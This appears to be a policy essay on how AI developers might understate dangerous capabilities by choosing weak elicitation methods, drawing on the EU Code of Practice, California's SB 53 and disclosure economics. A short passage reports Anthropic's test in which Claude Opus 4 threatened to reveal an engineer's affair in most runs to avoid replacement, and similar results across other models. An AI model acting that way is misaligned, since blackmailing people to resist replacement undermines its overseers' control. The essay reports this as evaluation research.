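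Suppose A's previous model went through a full assessment and solved 20 tasks with the old published method, and the new one solves 22. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of those the testers might have chosen, each score has a standard error of about four tasks, so A could call the difference negligible. With the preprint's harness, the previous model solves 27 tasks and the new one 44. A could rely on the smaller difference only by claiming that the preprint was not state of the art. Even then, A would have other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk had increased, because the new model solved 44 tasks with the preprint's harness.

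The exemption is more useful to a company that improves its models in small steps. If each of A's next five models solves three more tasks than the one before, the score rises from 22 to 37. But if A compares each model only with the previous one, every increase looks minor, and external evaluators might not test any of the five.

It is unclear whether the Code permits this. A reference model must have completed the full assessment process, and Samwald and colleagues elsewhere refer to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process. The AI Office could therefore say that a model which skipped external evaluation has not completed the full process. A would then have to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders had tested. This is the better reading because it prevents many small increases from adding up unnoticed, but the appendix doesn't state it outright.

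A model already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the process, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This probably matters most for small models, since a flagship model of late 2026 is unlikely to score as low as its predecessors from before July 2025. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the duties it skipped, which is half the time A expects to sell its model.

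OpenAI's framework uses this exemption for the six-monthly updates, and a METR template for companies drafting their own frameworks has a section on it. The Code also exempts models that have not changed, and OpenAI describes this exemption more broadly than the Code does. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, and it does not mention changes in the model's tendencies or access to tools. OpenAI's document is a public summary, so the version the AI Office receives may follow the Code more closely.

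### Industry practice and California's SB 53

Under the Code, the state of the art goes beyond best practice, so common practice cannot be its upper limit. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' practices with the Code's measures. Such a comparison can help show that a measure is feasible, but it cannot show that no better one exists.

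California's SB 53 gives industry practice a larger role. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a stricter bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 but was vetoed by the governor. The sponsor then moved from direct mandates to transparency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a framework if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

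Such a developer must write, implement and publish a frontier AI framework. The official summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) says the framework describes how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer must describe its approach but does not have to use the best available test. If most companies allow a few attempts with a simple harness, A can accurately call that the consensus. The preprint becomes part of the consensus only when other developers adopt it, and each can wait for the others to do so first.

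The law is stricter about promises. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general enforces. A might choose between two sentences for its framework:

- "We test with the strongest elicitation method known to us and allow at least 50 million tokens per attempt."
- "We use appropriate elicitation methods, informed by industry best practice."

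If A relied on the 22 while knowing about the 44, it would clearly breach the first sentence but probably not the second. The precise promise therefore exposes A to penalties without giving it any legal benefit. A can also change its framework if it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasts this with New York's RAISE Act as it stood before the 2026 amendments. That version required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under such a rule, a vague framework would protect A much less, because a court could ask whether ignoring the preprint was reasonable.

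The group also wants federal agencies to be able to set binding standards, which could draw on best practices that emerge from companies' commitments. This would stop a company from relying on a weak framework, but it could create another ratchet effect, because developers would have another reason to promise little if their voluntary commitments might later become legal requirements.

Vagueness has drawbacks for A too. A must explain in its framework how it defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about that risk. A can also have an honest reason to avoid precise figures, because a budget of 50 million tokens may be inadequate within a year.

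OpenAI's documents show how a company can separate legal duties from broader ambitions. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of several laws and serves as the company's SB 53 framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that its separate Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. If OpenAI broke a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework, California might find it harder to show a breach of the SB 53 framework. OpenAI gives an ordinary reason for having two documents: they may define catastrophic risk differently, and only one depends on legal computing thresholds.

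### What changed between the Code's drafts

The Code's drafters tried more precise rules first. The second draft, published on 19 December 2024, contained key performance indicators, including one for elicitation based on the engineering hours a company spent. The drafters removed it in March 2025 because it did not suit the size and structure of many providers and would not have been sufficient, since a company could spend 500 hours on a poor harness. They dropped several other indicators as vulnerable to "specification gaming", meaning a company could meet the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. General wording avoids that problem but leaves companies more freedom to interpret the rules narrowly.

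| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of elicitation | The "upper limit" of current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities | The full range of capabilities that can likely be attained |
| State of the art | Takes account of industry consensus and AI Office guidance | The forefront of the field, beyond best practice |
| Exemption by comparison | Only for models derived directly from a safe one | For any model that meets the conditions in Appendix 2 |
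| Evaluation and elicitation tools | Larger signatories must share them where necessary to assess or mitigate risk | A recital recognises the advantages of sharing methods |
| Better evaluation methods | Signatories must do exploratory research where necessary | Signatories must do open-ended testing, and a recital encourages advances |

The final definition of the state of the art is stricter for A than the third draft's, because A can no longer cite industry consensus as part of it. But the removal of the duty to share helps A much more than the stricter definition hurts it. Under the third draft, A might have had to give its original harness to other developers and outside evaluators, by releasing the code or through a secure channel, before any university team rediscovered it.

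The wider exemption is also notable because the drafters had warned in March that an overly broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole", and had asked for critical feedback. But a recital in the second draft had already suggested lighter measures for models expected to behave like others that companies had deployed safely.

It is hard to tell which of these changes AI companies wanted. The drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and in their notes they usually credit "stakeholders" without naming them. Hugging Face hosts open models, and its comment on the third draft, *EU AI Act*, welcomed the attempt to avoid duplicate work on derived models, but that is not the same as asking for the wider exemption in the final text. The drafters' notes do not show a company asking for weaker elicitation.

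### What developers report about elicitation

Developers generally agree that tests should bring out what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full capability elicitation among the features companies' policies share, and describes it as an intention not to underestimate the model. Companies often say little in their model reports about how they carried out that intention. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers, five had no entry for elicitation.

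OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini says that the company tried further training, harnesses and prompts, and that the results are a lower bound on the models' capabilities. The 2026 framework also treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because harnesses and techniques keep improving. It says OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. But the framework gives no token budget, number of attempts or description of a harness, so readers cannot judge how far a model's true capability might exceed its reported score.

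OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) appeared on 31 July, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. It describes how the company follows the Code through testing before release, system cards, outside red-teamers and its two frameworks. It also mentions work with the American and British government institutes that test AI, and calls for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules. It does not discuss elicitation, but a short policy article for general readers would not normally do so, and the omission is almost no evidence of how thoroughly OpenAI tests.

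In June 2025 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly did not support the companies' safety claims. He wrote that the companies rarely explained why high scores were still safe, and that they under-elicited their models and disclosed too little for outsiders to tell by how much. The three still disclosed more than their peers. The following month, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that, of the seven companies it assessed, only these three reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

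Academic researchers compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, but part of the fall may be because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies. The fall suggests a general decline in openness. Because the index also covers matters such as training data and computing power, it cannot show that companies became more secretive about elicitation in particular.

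STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is more relevant to this problem. It appeared in August 2025 with examples of good reporting and a three-page template for reporting chemical and biological tests. If a company followed the standard but used few attempts or a simple harness, readers of its report could see that and object.

If someone wrote a cyber version of the template, though, A could comply with it by describing the old method accurately and reporting 22. The template would also need a line for stronger methods that the developer knew about but chose not to use in order to reveal narrowing.

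### Telling narrowing from ordinary constraints

If a preprint appeared a week before A's release and its harness took a month to adapt, A could honestly say it didn't have time to use it. A could then widen its safety margin and retest soon after the launch. The explanation would be less convincing if A ran the new harness for a product demonstration that same week, or if its evaluation team was short of time before every release.

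In other cases the science is immature. The third draft of the Code called the state of the art in systemic risk assessment "under-developed". OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may address such risks better than testing before release. But the Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI may simply doubt the available tests. Internal documents showing that its researchers trusted a test whose results the company ignored would instead suggest strategic narrowing.

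Testers also need comparable results. If A changes its harness with every model, it cannot tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the harness. ARC Prize solved this by reporting GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses. A could likewise publish the 22 for comparison and use the 44 to choose safeguards, so comparability is a poor reason for leaving out the higher score.

A pattern of choices would be more informative than a single one. Suppose that ten of 20 published methods put A's model in the high-risk tier and the other ten leave it below. A uses nine of the 20, at most one of which puts the model in the tier. If the tier had no influence on A's choices, a selection this lopsided would occur only about 0.3% of the time. But methods that raise scores a lot may also need more computing time, and A may have avoided them for that reason. An investigator would have to compare methods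 that need similar computing time.

It would also help to know when A adopted the rule. A company that has not yet tested a model cannot know how excluding preprints will affect the model's score. If A adopted the rule the day after its engineers first saw the score of 44, the explanation about scientific quality would be much harder to believe. The AI Office could check the timing by asking A for its recorded reasons and the test logs.

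## Reputation and recruiting as reasons to publish

Developer A would lose some goodwill among researchers and officials by keeping its harness secret. It would lose less if it could earn the same goodwill by publishing something that reveals less, such as a set of test questions or a paper about an older model.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

If scientists will accept lower pay in return for permission to publish, secrecy costs their employer money. This cost is hard to measure because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. Suppose an average biologist can earn €100,000 at a secretive company or €80,000 at one that allows publishing, while an outstanding biologist can earn €150,000 or €120,000. If the average biologist takes the secretive job and the outstanding one takes the open job, salary data will show that the biologist who publishes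 earns €20,000 more, even though publishing meant a 20% pay cut for either of them.

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) avoided this problem by comparing the job offers each person received, in a sample of postdoctoral biologists with several offers. Jobs that gave more room for science paid less, even when Stern left out academic positions. The result appeared only when he controlled for differences between individuals, as the example would suggest. Economists often quote the discount as roughly a quarter of salary, though the figure comes from a single profession more than 20 years ago.

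The amount of pay people would give up to publish varies widely around the average. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to enter the job market. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. People who wanted recognition from their peers or hoped to contribute to society required more pay to give up publishing, while those who cared more about money required less.

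Sauermann and Roach found that candidates who thought themselves very able, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more pay to give up publishing. These candidates also cost more to hire even when the job let them publish. A company that lets the best researchers publish therefore still has to pay them more than other candidates, though less than if it didn't let them publish.

*The Price of Silence*, an earlier study by the same researchers, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from companies that differed only in their publishing opportunities. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden. A secretive company could therefore fill its jobs without paying much extra, but it would probably get less able staff. Because the jobs were hypothetical, unlike the real offers Stern used, the answers are better evidence of how much people differ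 than of what a company would pay.

People who dislike secrecy may also avoid industry. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industrial jobs had a weaker "taste for science" than those who preferred academic ones, and cared more about salary and access to resources. AI companies offer plenty of both, while academic evaluators often cannot afford to run a leading model thousands of times, so a researcher may accept restrictions on publishing to do the work at all.

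### Would A's engineers leave?

No comparable wage study of AI evaluation researchers appears to exist, and biologists may be a poor guide because pay in AI is much higher. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that only a few senior people received such offers. But people who choose to test models for dangerous capabilities may care more than most about contributing to society, one of the motives that raised the price of publishing in the 2014 survey.

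Salaries alone are unlikely to change A's decision. Suppose A has 50 evaluation researchers who would each demand €1 million a year if they could never publish. If permission to publish reduced their salaries by a quarter, A would save €12.5 million a year, far less than the €60 million that stronger safeguards would cost in the earlier example. Blocking one paper would also lose A only part of that saving, since its staff could still publish their other work.

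Losing the engineers who built the harness could hurt A more. Sauermann and Roach point out that some scientists publish mainly to improve their future pay. If A blocked the paper that would have built these engineers' reputations, they might ask for more money or leave. California generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law would still forbid them to take the harness, but they would know that a much stronger method was possible, and they might look for a different one at a company that let them publish it.

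A 2025 dispute at OpenAI suggests that researchers may leave over limits on publication, though the research at issue was in economics. WIRED reported that December that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. It relied on four anonymous sources, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. The sources said the change had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope.

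Tom Cunningham was one of those who left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". He went to METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Restrictions on publishing can therefore lead researchers to leave a developer for an organisation that evaluates developers' models.

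The episode is also evidence that the recruiting incentive has limits. If the sources are right, OpenAI became more guarded even though it lost at least two researchers. An evaluation engineer might be harder to replace than an economist, but A would still have to choose between accepting some departures and publishing something that could hurt its business.

### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

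Google DeepMind has a longer tradition of open research, and its reported change of policy is closer to A's situation. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

DeepMind's new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people said researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" now. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017.

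The reported reason was competition. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), an Investing.com report, describes a shift towards commercialising the laboratory's technology. None of these accounts mentions the AI Act or its standard for evaluations. But a rule made for commercial reasons can still delay the publication of an evaluation method, especially one that would also improve a product, as A's harness would.

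Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. This is closer to narrowing than the embargo, because the content of the results seems to have influenced whether outsiders saw them. But a weak result on an ordinary benchmark embarrasses a company by making its model look less capable, while A's harness would make A's model look more capable and therefore more dangerous. A company that thought only about marketing might suppress every unflattering comparison and still gladly publish a harness that doubled its model's score.

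The embargo shows how a company can limit the damage to recruitment. Researchers can still put the paper on their CVs after six months, so many may prefer a delay at a well-funded laboratory to freedom to publish at one with less computing power. A could offer its engineers the same terms, and the paper would then appear too late to inform the release decision.

### When outsiders read silence as bad news

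Reputation might push A towards disclosure even if its engineers did not care. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a "persuasion game", in which an interested party tries to influence a decision by choosing which facts to report. Its main example is a salesman and a customer, but it also mentions a regulated firm and its regulator. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

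In Milgrom's game, the salesman may report a fact, conceal it or describe it vaguely, but he cannot misreport it. This is realistic if a demonstration would expose a lie or the law punishes false claims. If reporting costs nothing and the customer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the customer assumes that the withheld information is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

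A regulator could reason in the same way about evaluations. Suppose it knows that every developer has tested its model with a private method, and that such methods raise the published score by 0 to 30 tasks, with every gain equally likely. If the regulator assumes an average gain of 15 for developers that say nothing, those with smaller gains will disclose them to get a better assessment. Only developers with gains between 15 and 30 are then silent, so the regulator assumes 22.5. Those with gains below 22.5 then disclose, and the assumption rises to 26.25. Developer A, whose gain is 24, would now rather disclose too. This continues until the regulator assumes a gain of 30 for anyone still silent.

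A vague statement would not help A, because an official this sceptical would assume the worst result consistent with "we used appropriate elicitation".

This argument, often called unravelling, depends on the official knowing that A has a result to hide. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives two theories of why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. In one, investors cannot punish silence severely because they don't know whether the manager has such information, and an uninformed manager would also be silent.

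*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller who tests a product with a test that is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result and says nothing about a bad one. Buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one, so they think somewhat better of a bad product than they should.

The same calculation works for developers. Let *p* be the chance that a developer has tested its model with a stronger private method. Developers disclose gains below some cutoff and stay silent about larger ones. A developer whose gain is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so the cutoff must equal the gain the official assumes after silence. If *t* is the cutoff as a fraction of the largest possible gain, then *p*(1 − *t*)² = (1 − *p*)(2*t* − 1). The table adds the assumed gain to A's published score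 of 22.

| Chance that a developer has a private result | Gain assumed after silence | Score the official assumes for A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.4 | 37.4 |
| 50% | 17.6 | 39.6 |
| 90% | 22.8 | 44.8 |
| 100% | 30.0 | 52.0 |

The high-risk tier starts at 40. If the official puts the chance that a developer has a private result at 50% or less, A stays just below the tier by saying nothing. At 90%, the official would put A in the tier anyway, though A would still look slightly better than it is. A prefers to reveal the 46 only when the official puts the chance above about 94%. The numbers are invented, and a real official might not reason so precisely, but the example shows how little an official would suspect a silent developer when private methods seem rare.

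The AI Office could change this by asking every signatory whether it has a stronger method, since a refusal to answer would then suggest that it does. The persuasion game assumes truthful reporting, so this remedy works only to the extent that the office can punish lies.

### A reputation for saying little

A company can also make its silence less suspicious by withholding good news as well as bad. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, studied senders who communicate repeatedly and sometimes have nothing to disclose. Senders who do have information may conceal some or all of their good news so that others can infer less from their later silences.

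A could do this by never publishing details of its elicitation, even when they were flattering. If it published its harness only when a model stayed below the tier, outsiders would eventually notice the pattern. A uniform embargo has a similar effect, because outsiders can't tell a strategic delay from a routine one. A company may also have adopted the embargo only to protect its products.

A company that hides its good results gets no credit for them. Secrecy therefore makes more sense for a company that expects future tests to go badly than for one that expects to stay below every threshold. A newcomer with a small model has little to conceal and could try to win trust by describing its methods fully. The developers with the strongest private methods are less likely to be in that position.

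Disclosure theory also explains the release of results better than the release of methods. Even if suspicion forced A to reveal its score of 46, a trusted evaluator could confirm the score without publishing the harness. Concern for its reputation may therefore be enough to make A honest about its own model without improving anyone else's tests.

### Public pressure for results

Outsiders can notice and criticize a missing disclosure, as they did when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. A model card describes how a company built and tested a model. Google and other companies had promised at an international summit to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called the omission an apparent violation of promises made at that summit and to the US government.

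Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks after the release. British lawmakers were still criticising Google that August, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The delay somewhat damaged Google's reputation, at least among people who follow AI policy, but Google still sold the model in the meantime.

Critics noticed the missing card because Google had promised one, but they could not confidently interpret the company's silence. Transformer pointed out that for weeks it was unclear whether Google had tested the model for safety at all. This kind of uncertainty protects a silent manager in Dye's theory. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its equivalent document, and explained that the model was not at the frontier. That may have been true, but readers had no test results to check it against.

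Nobody had promised to publish a stronger harness, so no journalist could report that one was missing. Google could satisfy the demand for a model card by publishing scores and a short description of its tests. Critics can ask how many attempts the model had or which tools it could use, but only if they know enough about elicitation. Public pressure is therefore more likely to produce another table of results than a method that would change the results.

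### The reaction to Anthropic's blackmail test

A company that discloses an alarming result may also attract criticism that a competitor that discloses less avoids. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails suggesting that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. When the emails described the new AI as more capable and sharing the model's values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

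Many news outlets reported in their headlines that Anthropic's new AI had resorted to blackmail. This happened in an artificial test whose designers had left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. But a reader of the headlines could easily have concluded that Claude was more dangerous than models whose developers had published no such test. Managers at other companies may have decided that publishing less is safer.

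The following month, Anthropic published a study of similar scenarios with 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and released the code. Models from several companies also chose blackmail at high rates. By sharing the method, Anthropic shifted the story from its own product to the whole industry. This suggests that once a company's bad result is public, the company benefits if other people run the same test on its competitors. Disclosure theory leaves out this reputational reason to publish a test.

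That reason could apply to A if the 46 leaked. A would then want journalists to know how a rival's model performed with the same harness, and publishing the harness would be the quickest way to find out. Before a leak, the incentive is much weaker because A can avoid the comparison by staying silent. Anthropic also had less to lose by releasing the blackmail test than A would by releasing its harness, because the blackmail test measured how a model tends to behave and did not risk putting Claude in a higher tier for dangerous capabilities.

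### Petri, Bloom and PaperBench

Developers have released useful evaluation tools, sometimes without a scandal to prompt them. Anthropic published Petri in October 2025. It uses one AI model to audit another through simulated conversations and simulated tools, and a further model to score the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Bloom followed in December, and it generates scenarios from a researcher's description of a behaviour to measure how often and how strongly that behaviour appears.

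These releases suggest that developers publish at least some of their best tests. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation for both a model's capabilities and its tendencies. By publishing Petri, Anthropic may have raised the standard for its own assessments of deception and loss of control. It also gave outsiders a cheap way to find embarrassing behaviour in Claude.

But neither tool is designed to find the most a model could do in a cyberattack or a biological weapons project. A company could run Petri on every release and still use a simple harness for its cyber tests. Tests of tendencies are also easier for a company to publish, because it can often train away the behaviour they reveal. If a test reveals a dangerous capability, the company may have to restrict something customers are paying for.

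OpenAI's PaperBench, released in April 2025, is a better counterexample because it includes elicitation. It measures whether a model can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, a skill relevant to whether AI could automate AI research. OpenAI published the tasks, the scoring system and two versions of the harness. With the basic version, OpenAI's o1 model scored about 13%. With the other version, which prevented the model from stopping early and prompted it to work one step at a time, it scored about 24%.

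Outsiders could therefore see the stronger method and how much it helped. They could also see that it did not help every model, since the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21% to about 16%. A would be withholding this kind of information. A developer's researchers can have good scientific reasons to publish elicitation details, because readers would otherwise have trouble knowing whether a low score reflected the model or the harness.

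But OpenAI risked little by doing so. On a smaller set of papers, o1 still scored well below the machine-learning PhDs OpenAI recruited for comparison, so the better harness gave no obvious reason for stronger safeguards. The same was true of its fine-tuning study of gpt-oss. PaperBench therefore doesn't show that a developer would publish a method that moved its own model into a higher tier.

### What the Code gives a developer for publishing

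The Code also offers a few rewards. In recital (e), Samwald and colleagues describe sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure as a way to save effort, and they expect that cooperation may involve information-sharing agreements, with proportionate protection for anything sensitive. A could therefore follow the spirit of the recital by sharing its harness privately with one partner. If the partner were a rival in the same position, both companies could test better while the published state of the art stayed the same.

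Recital (f) offers recognition to providers that can show equal or better safety by alternative means that are more efficient. Under the recital, such an innovation should count as advancing the state of the art and merit "consideration for wider adoption". This fits a harness that gives the same result as an existing one for half the price. It fits A's harness less well, because A's main contribution is a more worrying result, and reaching the same level of safety would then cost more.

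Wider adoption is also a mixed reward for A. A would benefit if its rivals had to use a method that A already understood, particularly if their models did badly with it. But the prospect also makes A hesitate, because a method that everyone adopts becomes the standard for A's next model too. The recital offers no payment, no grace period and no promise that the AI Office will treat A's model more leniently.

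Appendix 3.4 gives publication a more concrete use. Signatories must have evaluation teams with suitable technical expertise and knowledge of the risk, and Samwald and colleagues list three kinds of evidence for this:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience;
- having designed or developed an evaluation method that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
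- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

These are alternatives, so A can staff its cyber team with experienced security engineers who have never published. A team member who published a good benchmark five years ago also qualifies without publishing again. The appendix covers whether the method is relevant to the risk, but not whether it is the best one the team knows.

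The second item may even favour test sets over harnesses. Other researchers can use a set of questions with many models for years, which helps it become "widely used", whereas a harness may need rebuilding for the next model. An engineer who wanted the qualification could publish A's 100 cyber tasks without the harness.

Publication matters more to independent evaluators, which have to convince developers that they have the expertise to do external evaluations. They can rarely point to products or confidential work for other clients, so a well-known method is one of their best advertisements. They also have no model of their own that could end up in a higher tier. The Code's rewards may therefore encourage the outside publishers that limit A's secrecy more than they encourage A.

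### What A could publish instead

A could get much of the available credit without releasing the harness before its model, perhaps by publishing the test set, the score or a delayed paper. The table compares these choices, assuming A has not yet released the model.

| Publication | What A gains | What other developers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tasks | Citations, and evidence of its staff's expertise | Run the same tasks, but with the weaker harness |
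| The 46, without the harness | Credit for candour | Learn that they should look for a better method |
| The harness, six months after release | Most of the scientific credit | Test better, but only from then on |
| The harness, before release | All of the credit, and a chance to be first | Test better at once |

A gives up the least by publishing the tasks. Researchers would value them, and the paper could report the 22 as an honest result of the published method. Publishing them could also make narrowing more effective, because if the tasks became popular, many people would judge A's model by its modest score. However, the tasks would lose some of their value to A, since other companies might train their models on them.

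Publishing the 46 would be more candid, but A would need the stronger safeguards immediately. A company willing to pay for those has already accepted the biggest drawback of being honest about its model. Its remaining reasons to withhold the harness would be commercial value and the danger of misuse, and goodwill from researchers might then be enough to persuade it to publish.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell between 2024 and 2025, so the general benefits of openness did not stop companies from disclosing less overall. Those benefits are probably weaker still for a single unpublished method that outsiders have never heard of. Recruitment could lead A to publish if the harness's inventors insisted on it and A could not replace them. They would need to insist on publication before the release, because an engineer who is satisfied with a paper next year gives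 A no reason to publish this year.
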